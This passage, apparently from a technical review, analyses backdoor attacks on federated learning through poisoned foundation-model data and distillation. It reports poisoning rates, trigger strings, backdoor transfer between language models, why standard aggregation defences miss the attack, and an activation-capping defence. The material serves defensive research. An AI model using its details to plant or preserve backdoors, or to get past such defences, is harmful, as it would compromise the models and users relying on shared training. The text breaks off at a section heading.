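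This help also worked against the attack, because the correctly labelled examples taught every client during pre-training to ignore the trigger. On SST-2 in the cross-device setting with IID data, the success rate was 32.61 percent with no attack and 0.13 percent with the dishonest client. Because 0.13 percent is an average over 50 clients, the rate on the dishonest client's own model was at most 6.5 percent, so the backdoor failed even there. The cross-device rows show that Fed-EBD is strong, but they are little evidence of what a capable dishonest client could achieve.

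With five clients, the attacker's own model can contribute up to 20 percentage points to the average. The 18.98 percent on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from one backdoored model and four clean ones. The three text results between 74 and 83 percent are too high for one model to produce, so the backdoor must have spread to the honest clients.

It is surprising that one client in five could do this. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) compared weight averaging with prediction averaging when some clients send worthless contributions. Its experiments covered attacks on accuracy, not backdoors, and all clients had similar data. Weight averaging collapsed when 10 percent of the clients sent random noise, while prediction averaging lost only a little accuracy when 45 percent sent random labels. Prediction averaging limits the damage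 because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a dishonest fraction α of the clients can move the average by at most α times a fixed distance.

FedMD averages logits, which are unbounded, and this may be how the dishonest client outvoted the others. Suppose four honest clients give the target class a logit of −1 and the dishonest one gives it 6, with the other class at 0. The target class averages (−4 + 6) / 5 = 0.4, which is above 0, so it wins. If the clients had sent probabilities instead, four would have sent 0.27 and one almost 1. The average would have been 0.41, below the 0.5 the target class needs to win. Li and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and their dishonest client did not deliberately inflate its scores.

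Sharing probabilities would not defend against Fed-EBD itself. Averaging them dilutes an error made by one client, but in Fed-EBD every client has learned the same wrong answer, so averaging preserves it.

### Less poison and less public data

Li and colleagues first varied the share of poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10 from 5 to 25 percent of each non-target class, in the cross-silo setting with IID data and differing models. The attack's success rate rose with the share, but 5 percent was enough to reach about 75 percent. At that share, 450 of the 10,000 pictures were poisoned, a quarter of the number in the main experiment, and the success rate was only about 5 points lower. A person checking a random sample of 100 pictures would expect to find four or five poisoned ones.

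They also varied how much of the public dataset the clients used for distillation. Li and Wang had suggested drawing a random subset in each round to reduce communication, and used 5,000 examples at a time. Cutting the share from 100 to 20 percent reduced attack success by at most 12 percent. Success rose with the amount of public data, which suggests that distillation helps preserve the backdoor.

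Neither test went down to zero. Testing clients that were pre-trained on the poisoned data and then distilled on clean data would have shown how much of the backdoor depends on repeated exposure. The closest available comparison is the group's 2024 work, in which a backdoor planted only in the starting model faded.

### When a backdoor passes from teacher to student

Research on ordinary distillation, where one teacher model trains one student, can help separate the two effects. In FedMD, the consensus acts as the teacher and every client is a student. Most of the recent experiments use text-generating language models, so their results apply only partly to small classifiers.

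One condition for a backdoor to pass through distillation is that the data contain the trigger or parts of it. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took six Llama 2 models with backdoors from earlier research and distilled each into a clean copy, using a public instruction dataset with no added triggers. All six students responded to the trigger less than 6 percent of the time. The trigger words were rare or absent in the instructions, so they almost never activated the teachers' backdoors. De Muri and colleagues then built triggers from three common words that often appear separately but seldom together. These backdoors passed to the students with success rates of up to about 60 percent, and the transfer was stronger when more of the instructions contained at least one of the words.

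A few triggered examples are enough to pass on a backdoor if the teacher reacts to them. In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added the trigger to 2 percent of the prompts and supplied no malicious answers of their own. The student's attack success reached 61.7 percent with standard distillation on fixed texts, the method closest to FedMD, and 89.2 percent when the student wrote the answers and the teacher scored them. When they removed the difference between the teacher's probabilities for triggered and clean versions of the same prompt, the student's extra response to the trigger almost disappeared. That difference must therefore have carried the backdoor.

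Matching a teacher's scores can also transfer more of a backdoor than learning from its final answers. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger. Students that learned only from the teachers' written output refused 1.7 percent of triggered requests, no more than untouched models did. Students that matched the teachers' scores refused 20.5 percent on average and 85.5 percent in the worst case. Some of the successful triggers were rare strings such as "BadMagic", although De Muri and colleagues found that rare triggers barely transfer. Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

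Having FedMD clients send only their top answer would probably not stop Fed-EBD, even though sharing scores looks like a weakness. Fed-EBD's public dataset contains the full trigger, and the top answer on those examples is already the target class. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, where some prompts also contained the trigger, students that learned from the teacher's text alone still reached 56.7 percent.

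Mislabelled examples can also plant a backdoor without a teacher. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, trained small language models on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which ended with the string "tq" and were labelled with a refusal. They measured selectivity, the refusal rate on "tq" minus the average refusal rate on six similar nonsense strings. Llama students scored 0.91 with a backdoored teacher and 0.89 without a teacher, and Gemma students scored 0.81 and 0.77. Only the smallest student, a Qwen model, depended on the teacher, scoring 0.51 with one and 0.01 without.

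The text triggers in Fed-EBD also came at the end, and the clients saw at least 1,000 mislabelled examples. Pre-training may well have planted the whole backdoor, and distillation may only have maintained it. In Sumit and colleagues' experiments, the teacher had a larger effect when the trigger appeared at random positions, raising the Gemma students' selectivity from 0.10 to 0.54.

A clean teacher has the opposite effect. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on triggered, mislabelled pictures while an honest teacher supplied the scores. The student's loss was a weighted sum:

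loss = (1 − λ) · (loss against the labels) + λ · (loss against the teacher's scores)

On CIFAR-10, attack success fell from close to 100 percent when the student used only the labels (λ = 0) to almost zero when it used only the teacher (λ = 1). *BackWeak* (2025) reports the reverse when the teacher is backdoored, with students inheriting more of the backdoor the more they relied on the teacher's outputs.

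In FedMD, clients learn from the public labels alone in pre-training and from the consensus alone in distillation. Distillation can therefore preserve the backdoor while most clients have it. If private training makes most clients forget the trigger, the consensus becomes clean, and distillation should start to erase the backdoor in the clients that still have it.

Ma and colleagues also found a way to make the attack work despite a clean teacher. They altered pictures of deer slightly so that the teacher classified them as frogs, and then added the trigger. The teacher's scores now supported the false label, and attack success on CIFAR-10 stayed above roughly 80 percent at every value of λ. They did not test this in federated learning. In FedMD, such pictures might keep the consensus on the target class even after the clients had forgotten the trigger, if the pictures also fooled the clients'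 different models.

### How different were the clients?

As in the group's 2024 paper, the clients in each Fed-EBD experiment shared one basic network and differed only in the number of extra layers (one to three) and their width (128, 192 or 256 units), which gives nine possible designs. Even three of the widest layers add only about 0.26 million weights to a ResNet-18, which has some 11 million. The ten clients in the original FedMD experiments were all convolutional networks too, but they differed more, with two to four convolutional layers of various widths. *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration* (2024), a later defence paper, also used ResNet-18 with added layers.

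Little can be learned from comparing such slightly varied models with identical ones. Over the twelve settings, attack success averaged 73.8 percent with varied models and 80.2 percent with identical ones. Most of that gap comes from one setting, AG-News with non-IID data and five clients, where success was 19.82 percent with varied models and 75.82 percent with identical ones. Without it, the averages are 78.7 and 80.6 percent. Li and colleagues call the two sets of results consistent, which is true of the averages but not of individual settings. They report one figure per setting and no measure of variation between runs, so the large gap on AG-News could be due to architecture or to chance in a single run. It could also arise if the consensus switches from backdoored to clean once enough clients forget the trigger.

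The attack should also work on clients whose models differ more, because the backdoor travels in examples and scores, which any architecture can learn from, rather than in weights. Ma and colleagues distilled a ResNet-18 into DeiT-Tiny, a transformer, which processes pictures quite differently. The student learned only from the teacher's scores, yet their altered pictures produced an attack success rate of 92 percent, compared with 19 percent for a student trained on clean data. When the student was another ResNet, the rates were 90 and 9 percent. Shrinking the student from 11.2 to 3.0 million weights made no difference either.

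Results are less consistent for language models from different developers. De Muri and colleagues distilled a backdoored Llama 2 into a Mistral model. When the backdoor made the teacher answer in French, the student did so for 68.6 percent of triggered prompts and 3.3 percent of others, a slightly better result for the attacker than with a Llama 2 student. When the backdoor unlocked harmful answers, the Mistral student gave them 20.7 percent of the time with the trigger and 21.1 percent without it, so it had become less safe in general but had not learned to respond to the trigger.

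## Seven standard defences tested against a poisoned foundation model

Fed-EBD exposed clients to poison in pre-training and again in every round of distillation, and its experiments did not separate the two effects. The third founding paper, which Li and colleagues posted in 2024 and published at the neural-network conference IJCNN in 2025, separated them and also tested existing defences. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 82 to 96 percent of triggered pictures. Four of the seven defences barely changed that rate, and none came close to stopping the attack.

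### Averaging within groups, distilling across them

The system in these experiments lets clients with different architectures train together. A foundation model generates 10,000 labelled examples. The server builds one starting model for each architecture, trains it on the generated data and sends it to the clients that use that architecture. Each round then has four steps:

1. The selected clients train their copies on private data for five passes and upload the weights.
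2. The server groups the uploaded models by architecture and averages the weights within each group.
3. The server trains each group's averaged model on the generated data, partly to match the average predictions of all the selected clients, whatever their group.
4. The server sends each group's model back to the clients in that group.

Weights mix only within a group, so knowledge passes between groups only in step 3. In FedMD the clients do the distillation and ignore the labels. Here the server does it and keeps using the labels. For a generated example x with label y, the loss of a group's model G is

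loss = α · CE(G(x), y) + (1 − α) · τ² · KL(softmax(G(x)/τ) ‖ softmax(ḡ(x)/τ))

CE is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and those computed from ḡ(x), the clients' averaged logits. A temperature τ above 1 makes both sets of probabilities more even, and α sets how much the labels count. Li and colleagues used τ = 1 and α = 0.2.

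This server also trains on the attacker's false labels in every round, which gives the attacker an advantage that FedMD does not. Averaging predictions alone can preserve a backdoor but cannot strengthen it. Suppose there are two classes, and the clients have almost forgotten the trigger, giving the target class an average probability of 10 percent for a triggered picture. The loss is then lowest when the group's model gives the target class 24 percent. If the clients returned that model unchanged, the next two rounds would raise the figure to 38 and then 50 percent. In practice the server's training stops short of the minimum and private training works to lower this probability, but the false labels continue to push it up.

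One of the paper's results is hard to reconcile with this. A larger α gives the false labels more weight, which should strengthen the backdoor, but Li and colleagues report, without explaining why, that attack success fell from 85 to 65 percent when α rose above 0.6.

### The experiments

The image experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs in 100 classes, and the text experiments used AG-News. Most cross-silo runs had ten clients and most cross-device runs had 100, of which the server sampled ten per round. The CIFAR-100 runs had fewer clients, with five in the cross-silo setting and 20 in the cross-device setting. Training lasted 50 rounds. The attacker poisoned 20 percent of the generated examples in every class except the target.

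For comparison, Li and colleagues ran a classic client attack, in which one client poisoned its data and amplified its update by 300 percent. They also added triggered examples to the server's distillation data to strengthen the attack.

Each client's clean accuracy was measured on test data with the same mix of classes as its own training data. This makes the task easier when the data are skewed, because a client that holds mostly two classes mainly has to tell those two apart. Without an attack, clients with different architectures averaged 94.8 percent on non-IID CIFAR-10 and 80.6 percent on the IID version.

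### How the defences work

Six of the seven defences act on the updates that clients send. The simplest is a norm threshold. The norm of an update is its overall length, treating all its numbers as one vector. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, shrink any update Δ that is longer than a limit M:

Δ′ = Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M)

With M = 2, an update of length 6 shrinks to a third of its size, and one of length 1.5 passes unchanged. The limit targets an attacker who tries to replace the shared model in one step. To outweigh 29 equal clients, the attacker must enlarge its update thirtyfold. In Sun and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, a limit of 3 stopped a single attacker who took part in every round, with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy.

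The differential privacy defence shortens updates in the same way and then adds random noise, which can drown out a small malicious contribution. Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, designed the method to hide whether a particular client took part in training. They limited the length of updates to the median norm in each round. The noise reduces accuracy most when there are few clients. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 97 percent without the method. With it, accuracy was 96 percent for 10,000 clients and 78 percent for 100. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), the source of the amplified client attack, also reports that limits strict enough and noise strong enough to stop the backdoor greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

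Krum keeps a single client's update and discards the rest. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, score each update by the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and choose the update with the lowest score. With n clients, of which up to f may be dishonest, the sum covers the n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. Suppose five clients, at most one of them dishonest, send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 5.0 for a single weight. Each score then covers two neighbours. The update of 1.1 has the lowest score, 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and the update of 5.0 scores about 27. The server applies 1.1 and discards the other three honest updates along with the suspicious one.

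ClipCluster, described by Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, shortens any update longer than the median length of all those received so far. It then splits the updates into two groups by the similarity of their directions and averages the larger group. This assumes that most clients are honest and push the model in roughly the same direction.

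SignGuard, which Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, filters updates by their norms and the signs of their entries. It first rejects updates whose norms are far from the median. It also calculates the shares of positive, negative and zero entries in each update, and keeps the largest cluster of updates with similar shares. Careful tampering can flip many signs without moving an update far from the others, so checking signs can expose attacks that Krum misses.

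RFOUT, named after "robust filtering of outliers", removes outlying updates before the server averages the rest.

Pruning acts on the finished model. The clients run their clean data through it and report how strongly each neuron responds. The server combines the reports and removes the least active neurons (20 percent in these tests), because neurons that respond weakly to clean inputs may serve mainly to recognise the trigger.

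Researchers still use many of these methods for comparison. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) lists Krum among the standard baselines for testing backdoor defences. Yet filtering updates is unreliable even against dishonest clients. In BackFed, Dao and colleagues found that no robust aggregation method reliably stopped attackers who optimise their triggers during training.

### Why there is no outlier to find

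When the backdoor comes from the foundation model, every client starts with it. Let w be the poisoned model that the server sends out. Honest client i trains on clean data and returns w + Δᵢ. The backdoor is in w, but the server looks for attacks in Δᵢ, which reflects nothing but clean data. Comparing whole models instead of updates does not help, because the shared part cancels:

(w + Δ₁) − (w + Δ₂) = Δ₁ − Δ₂

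The updates may even weaken the backdoor slightly, since training on clean data tends to remove it gradually. If one client's data removed it unusually fast, that client's update could look like an outlier, and Krum might discard the most helpful update.

The server also filters updates in step 2, before it trains on the poisoned examples in step 3, so even a perfect filter would miss the poison added afterwards. Krum's guarantee also requires n > 2f + 2, which means that fewer than half the clients can be malicious, but here all the clients carry the backdoor even though none is dishonest.

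Some defences, such as FLTrust, check updates using a small dataset that the server holds. *Beyond Corner Patches* lists FLTrust, but Li and colleagues did not test it. The dataset would need to come from a source other than the compromised foundation model, because data from that model could make a backdoored update look normal.

Mixed architectures further reduce the number of updates a filter can compare. Updates of different shapes cannot be compared number by number, so a server would normally compare only those from clients with the same design. The extra layers in these experiments allowed nine designs. Ten clients choosing among them at random would form about six groups, most with one or two members, but Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate one attacker. Li and colleagues do not report how many designs were in use, so their groups may have been larger.

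### Results with mixed architectures

The table shows cross-silo results for clients with different architectures. "Success" is the attack success rate in percent, and "lost" is the fall in clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 IID: success | Lost | CIFAR-10 non-IID: success | Lost | CIFAR-100 non-IID: success | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.77 | – | 92.69 | – | 86.89 | – |
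| Norm threshold | 77.39 | 3.28 | 87.54 | 1.48 | 55.04 | 3.92 |
| Differential privacy | 87.35 | 16.22 | 87.60 | 3.64 | 51.78 | 4.15 |
| Krum | 93.74 | 0.52 | 89.02 | 31.58 | 85.92 | 6.04 |
| ClipCluster | 93.47 | 1.22 | 89.30 | 0.36 | 84.24 | 1.52 |
| SignGuard | 93.75 | 0.34 | 90.98 | 0.32 | 84.76 | 0.27 |
| RFOUT | 93.74 | 0.40 | 91.03 | 0.21 | 64.77 | 0.14 |
| Pruning | 72.55 | 2.90 | 64.73 | 0.69 | 71.01 | 1.12 |

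The four methods that select or discard updates did almost nothing on IID CIFAR-10, where attack success stayed within 0.3 points of the undefended 93.77 percent. Small differences elsewhere in the table may be due to chance. Bi and Li's *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration* reports the same figures for the seven defences but different ones for the undefended system, where attack success on CIFAR-10 differs by up to 1.7 points between the two papers.

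RFOUT's 64.77 percent on CIFAR-100 may be a misprint for 84.77, which would match the neighbouring rows. Li and colleagues write that RFOUT's results often stay close to those of the undefended system, as they did in the other heterogeneous image tests.

On non-IID CIFAR-10, Krum reduced clients' accuracy by 31.58 points, and attack success remained at 89 percent. In the matching test with identical architectures, accuracy fell by 44.44 points. Li and colleagues say they tuned the defences to lose no more than 10 percent, but the loss exceeds 10 points in five of the 56 heterogeneous image results.

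Such losses can occur without an attack. Li, Ngai and Voigt tested Krum on CIFAR-10 with 20 honest clients. It reached 72.0 percent accuracy on IID data, compared with 80.2 percent for plain averaging, and 27.1 percent on strongly non-IID data, compared with 63.4 percent. Krum uses a single client's update for everyone, and when the data are skewed, that client may have no examples of some classes.

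Li and colleagues call pruning the most effective of the seven defences. On CIFAR-10, it did give the lowest attack success in all four heterogeneous settings. On CIFAR-100, however, the norm threshold did better than pruning in all four, with an accuracy loss of less than 4 points. Li and colleagues do not discuss this result, which is hard to explain. Shrinking honest updates should slow the clean training that gradually removes the backdoor, so one would expect a norm threshold, if anything, to protect the backdoor.

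Pruning removes the least active neurons after the last round of distillation, so the server cannot put the backdoor back. It also does not depend on finding an unusual client. But attack success stayed above 60 percent in every heterogeneous test. Li and colleagues fixed the pruning rate at 20 percent, so their results do not show whether removing more neurons would have helped. The later defence by Bi and Li also works inside the model, but limits how strongly neurons can respond instead of removing them.

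The results on AG-News were similar. With mixed architectures and IID data, attack success was 79.17 percent without a defence, 78.56 percent with a norm threshold and 76.27 percent with Krum. Pruning reduced it to 62.88 percent. Differential privacy reduced it to 43.94 percent but lowered accuracy by 16.57 points. The attacker would still have a usable backdoor at that rate, since more than two in five triggered articles would receive the chosen label.

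Li and colleagues did not run the seven defences against their own dishonest client, so the paper doesn't show that these implementations stop the attacks they were designed for. The argument about outliers is a good reason to expect the four selection methods to fail against a poisoned foundation model however well they are implemented. It applies less to pruning, which might do better with a different implementation or setting.

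### Mixed architectures mainly hinder the dishonest client

Li and colleagues ran both attacks on identical and mixed architectures. The table gives attack success rates in the cross-silo setting, without defences.

| Dataset and client data | Dishonest client, identical | Dishonest client, mixed | Foundation model, identical | Foundation model, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 40.58 | 33.03 | 93.83 | 93.77 |
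| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 29.44 | 24.05 | 92.13 | 92.69 |
| CIFAR-100, IID | 63.87 | 29.29 | 87.31 | 88.13 |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID | 19.60 | 22.34 | 83.37 | 86.89 |

On CIFAR-100 with IID data, the success rate of the dishonest client's attack fell from 63.87 percent with uniform architectures to 29.29 percent with mixed ones, while the foundation-model attack stayed near 88 percent. The drop among honest clients may be larger, because these figures are averages over five clients, one of them dishonest. If the trigger always worked on the attacker's own model, the average for the four honest models fell from about 55 percent to about 12 percent.

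The two attacks spread differently. When all clients share an architecture, the server averages the dishonest client's weights directly into everyone's model. With mixed architectures, those weights reach only the client's own group. The client influences other groups only through the averaged predictions in step 3, where it is one contributor among several. A poisoned foundation model doesn't depend on either route, because the server trains every group's model on the same poisoned examples.

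However, CIFAR-100 with IID data accounts for most of the difference. In the other three rows, the dishonest client averaged 29.9 percent with identical architectures and 26.5 percent with mixed ones. On non-IID CIFAR-100, it did slightly better with mixed ones. As in the Fed-EBD experiments, the clients' models differed only in a few layers near the output, so this was a mild test of model heterogeneity.

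The dishonest client could also have scaled its update further. By Sun and colleagues' formula, one of ten equal clients must enlarge its update tenfold to replace the shared model, well above the 300 percent used here. A larger update might have made the attack more effective, but it would also have been easier to catch with a norm threshold.

In the cross-device setting, the dishonest client's attack had almost no effect on either kind of system. Its highest success rate was 8.08 percent, on non-IID CIFAR-10, where an unattacked system scored 7.63 percent. As in 2023, the foundation-model attack succeeded far more often, 82 to 96 percent of the time.

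Differences in the clients' data had little effect on the foundation-model attack. With mixed architectures, moving from IID to non-IID data lowered its success rate by 1 to 4 points. Li and colleagues suggest this may come from the test, because the triggered test images covered all classes evenly while the clients' training data did not.

### Poisoning one stage at a time

The most useful experiment for a defender is the ablation, in which Li and colleagues poisoned only one stage of training at a time, using IID CIFAR-10 in the cross-silo setting. In one version, the server trained the starting models on clean generated data and used the poisoned set only for distillation. In the other, it trained the starting models on the poisoned set and distilled with a copy of that set without the triggered pictures.

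| Data for the starting models | Data for distillation | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Poisoned | Above 80 percent throughout training |
| Clean | Poisoned | Takes about 40 rounds to reach 80 percent |
| Poisoned | Clean | High at first, then fades to about 10 percent |
| Clean | Clean | About 2 percent at the end |

Results were similar for identical and mixed architectures. Clean accuracy barely changed in any version, so an operator who watched only accuracy could not have told the versions apart.

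Starting from poisoned models speeds up the attack, and repeated distillation on poisoned data makes the backdoor last. When the distillation data are clean, honest training gradually removes the backdoor. The clients' models still carry it in the early rounds, but they pass on little of it through pictures without the trigger, as in De Muri and colleagues' experiments. When only the distillation data are poisoned, the attack is slower but not prevented, because the server has to teach the backdoor to models that began clean, against the clients' honest training in every round.

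The public dataset is therefore the place for the server's operator to intervene. Cleaning it removes most of the backdoor even if the starting model is already poisoned, whereas cleaning only the starting model delays the backdoor by about 40 rounds. The dataset is also easier to inspect than anything the clients hold, since it sits on the server and contains no private records. An operator who discovers the poison halfway through training could replace the dataset and continue. The ablation suggests that the backdoor would then fade, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

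Removing only some of the poisoned pictures may not stop the attack. With poison in both stages, attack success on CIFAR-10 exceeded 80 percent once more than a tenth of each non-target class was poisoned, or about 900 of the 10,000 pictures. The main experiments poisoned 1,800, so the attack would still work if a filter removed almost half of them.

More training on clean data does not make up for a poisoned dataset either. Li and colleagues varied the ratio of clients' training passes over their own data to distillation passes on the server from 0.5 to 2.5. Attack success fell slightly as the ratio rose but stayed above 80 percent. Varying the temperature between 0.5 and 10 made little difference.

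### Why the text backdoor of 2023 lasted

The ablation seems to contradict the group's first study, in which Li and colleagues poisoned only the starting model. After 50 rounds, they still measured success rates of about 94 percent or more on text and 74 percent or more on pictures, compared with 10 percent in the ablation.

For images, the amount of clean training probably explains much of the gap. The 2023 experiment on CIFAR-10 was cross-device, so each client had about 500 pictures and made three passes over them per round. In the ablation, each client had about 5,000 pictures and made five passes, almost 17 times as much training per round at the same learning rate. The server then trained each model for five more passes on clean generated pictures. The later study's models were also more accurate, at about 81 percent compared with 65 to 69 percent, which is consistent with their having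 moved further from the starting point.

The triggers also differed, but that should have made the 2023 backdoor fade faster, not more slowly, because its trigger appeared on only one class of pictures. If the amount of training is the main cause, a poisoned starting model may be more dangerous in cross-device systems, where each client has little data, but the ablation covered only the cross-silo setting.

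Text may behave differently from images. The clients in 2023 fine-tuned DistilBERT at a low learning rate, which helps a backdoor survive. The film-review trigger, the meaningless word "cf", would also almost never appear in honest clients' texts. Language models represent each word by a list of numbers called an embedding, which tends to change little when the word is missing from the training text. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) uses this by confining the poison to the embeddings of rare words. A norm threshold only mildly disrupted that attack, and about 75 percent of the backdoor survived noise strong enough to harm the main task.

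The rarity of a trigger word cannot fully explain why the backdoor lasted, though, because the news trigger was an ordinary sentence, "I watched this 3D movie", and it lasted almost as well as "cf".

In the later AG-News tests, with ten clients, the same trigger sentence and poison in both stages, attack success was 76.07 percent on IID data and 71.00 percent on non-IID data. In the 2023 tests, with ten clients and poison only in the starting model, it was above 95 percent on both. If repeated distillation strengthened a text backdoor as it does an image backdoor, the later figures should have been higher. The clients made five passes per round in the later study instead of three, which may have eroded the backdoor faster, but the two studies also differ in how they generated and poisoned the data.

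Li and colleagues ran the ablation only on images, so whether clean distillation data would remove a backdoor from a text model remains untested. The 2023 results suggest it might not. An operator training a text classifier would need to check the starting model as well as the public dataset.

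## Limiting activations in the shared model: a defence built for this threat

The seven earlier defences mostly compare clients with one another, which helps little when every client carries the same backdoor. Bi and Li's *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration* instead limits how strongly the shared model's neurons can respond to any input. Li also co-wrote the three founding papers. On CIFAR-10 with mixed architectures, IID data and ten clients, the defence cut attack success from 93.36 to 5.98 percent and lowered clean accuracy by 2.46 points. The best of the seven earlier defences left attack success at 72.55 percent in the same setting.

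### Why a trigger should produce large activations

An activation is the number that a neuron passes on to the next layer. Bi and Li assume that triggered inputs cause unusually large activations wherever the backdoor came from. If so, the server can block the trigger without knowing who planted the backdoor or what the trigger looks like.

The premise and most of the method come from *MM-BD* (2022), a study of non-federated image classifiers. A trigger looks much the same in every poisoned picture, while the pictures in a class such as cats vary in colour, pose and lighting, so training links the trigger unusually strongly to the target class. The trigger also has to outweigh all the evidence for the true class in the picture.

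A linear model, in which each part of the input adds to the class scores, shows how much a trigger must change them. Suppose that after training, the labelled class leads every other class by at least τ on every training picture. On a clean picture of a dog, "dog" then scores at least τ higher than "cat". The same picture with the trigger is labelled "cat", so "cat" must score at least τ higher than "dog". The trigger alone must therefore shift the difference between the two scores by at least 2τ, twice the minimum lead on a clean picture. If τ = 3, the shift is at least 6 points.

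Deep networks are not linear, and the argument does not establish whether the shift comes from a few very active neurons or many slightly active ones. Capping each neuron's activation works well only in the first case.

MM-BD fits its caps on a small set of clean images, 20 per class in the main test. A federated server has no such set, because the real data belong to the clients. It has only the generated dataset, which may be poisoned.

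### Fitting the caps

Bi and Li add a stage to each round, after the server has combined the clients' models:

1. The server gives each neuron in certain layers a cap, z, and replaces its activation v with the smaller of v and z. In ResNet-18, these are the last layers of the network's four main stages.
2. It adjusts the caps for about five steps on the generated data, leaving the model's weights alone.
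3. It compares the accuracy of the capped and uncapped models on the generated data. If the caps cost less than a permitted loss, Δπ, it multiplies a penalty λ by 1.1 to tighten them. Otherwise it divides λ by 1.1.
4. It sends the clients the model without the caps.

The caps in step 2 minimise

H = Σ (Ḡ_c(x) − G_c(x))² + λ · Σ ‖z_l‖

G_c(x) is the uncapped model's logit for class c on picture x, and Ḡ_c(x) is the capped model's. The first sum, over all generated pictures and classes, keeps the capped model's outputs close to the original ones. The second sum, over the lengths of the cap vectors z_l (one for each capped layer), pushes the caps down. Bi and Li match outputs instead of maximising accuracy because some of the dataset's labels may be false.

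Clients receive the caps only when training ends, because a dishonest client that had them earlier could train its backdoor to work beneath them. However, the backdoor stays in the weights throughout, so a client that uses the model before the last round or later removes the caps has no protection.

For example, a layer might have three neurons. The first responds to dogs, the second to cats and the third mainly to the trigger. The score for "dog" is the first activation, and the score for "cat", the target class, is the sum of the other two. The three activations are capped at 4, 4 and 1 respectively.

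| Picture | Activations | Dog score, cat score | Activations with caps | Dog score, cat score with caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | 4, 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 4, 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Clean cat | 1, 4, 1 | 1, 5 | 1, 4, 1 | 1, 5 |
| Dog with trigger | 4, 1, 9 | 4, 10 | 4, 1, 1 | 4, 2 |

These caps leave the scores for both clean pictures unchanged, and the model classifies the triggered dog as a dog again. Optimising the objective on the two clean pictures alone would give these caps. Lowering all three from 10 to these values shortens the cap vector from 17.3 to 5.7 without changing the clean scores, but lowering them further would start to change those scores.

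### Results with mixed architectures

Bi and Li used the same kind of system, client models and poisoned share as the 2024 founding paper. When client models have different architectures, the server presumably fits a separate set of activation caps for each architecture, though Bi and Li do not describe this.

| Setting | Client data | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with caps | Accuracy lost (points) |
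|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-silo | IID | 93.36 | 5.98 | 2.46 |
| CIFAR-10, cross-silo | non-IID | 91.56 | 20.17 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100, cross-silo | IID | 89.31 | 9.92 | 3.80 |
| CIFAR-100, cross-silo | non-IID | 84.19 | 3.36 | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-10, cross-device | IID | 96.44 | 16.57 | 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10, cross-device | non-IID | 92.22 | 23.13 | 1.41 |
| CIFAR-100, cross-device | IID | 90.90 | 14.17 | 3.38 |
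| CIFAR-100, cross-device | non-IID | 89.02 | 9.69 | 1.45 |

None of the seven earlier defences got below 51.78 percent in any of these settings. The paper gives one figure per setting and no measure of variation between runs, but the caps are still clearly better against this attack.

Mixed architectures made the defence slightly weaker. With caps in place, attack success was higher for mixed architectures than for identical ones in all eight comparisons, but never by more than 5 points. As in the founding papers, the models differed only near the output, and all had the same capped layers.

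Bi and Li write that neither the number of clients nor data heterogeneity significantly affects the defence, but the CIFAR-10 results do not fit that claim. In the cross-silo setting, attack success with caps was 5.98 percent on IID data and 20.17 percent on non-IID data. On CIFAR-100, it was higher on IID data, so heterogeneity seems to matter, but not in a consistent direction. With mixed architectures, attack success was also always higher in the cross-device setting than in the matching cross-silo setting.

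The highest figure, 23.13 percent, overstates the backdoor's remaining effect, because the unattacked system already scored 7.63 percent in the matching 2024 test. The attack still accounts for the other 15 points or so. The caps reduced accuracy little or not at all in the two settings where they worked worst, so tighter caps might have worked better there.

### Backdoors planted by clients

The results against dishonest clients are weaker, though Bi and Li present the caps as a single defence against both kinds of attack. They compromised two clients in the cross-silo setting, on CIFAR-10 with identical architectures, and tried three triggers: a small patch, a pattern blended faintly into the whole image (Blend) and a faint wave-like signal (SIG).

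| Trigger | IID: no defence | IID: with caps | Non-IID: no defence | Non-IID: with caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 96.50 | 29.25 | 60.38 | 30.08 |
| Blend | 90.04 | 41.27 | 92.36 | 37.36 |
| SIG | 85.42 | 22.43 | 73.52 | 36.34 |

The caps also reduced accuracy more here, by up to 6.8 points, compared with 1.48 points or less when nobody attacked. The paper does not test the seven earlier defences against these attacks, so it doesn't show whether caps are the better choice when clients are the main concern.

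The patch result counts against the premise that a backdoor's origin does not matter. With identical architectures and IID data, the caps reduced the foundation model's patch backdoor to 4.68 percent, but the dishonest clients' patch backdoor only to 29.25 percent. Dishonest clients retrain their backdoor on real pictures in every round, which may make it stronger or spread it over more neurons. Bi and Li do not discuss the difference.

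### Caps fitted on poisoned data

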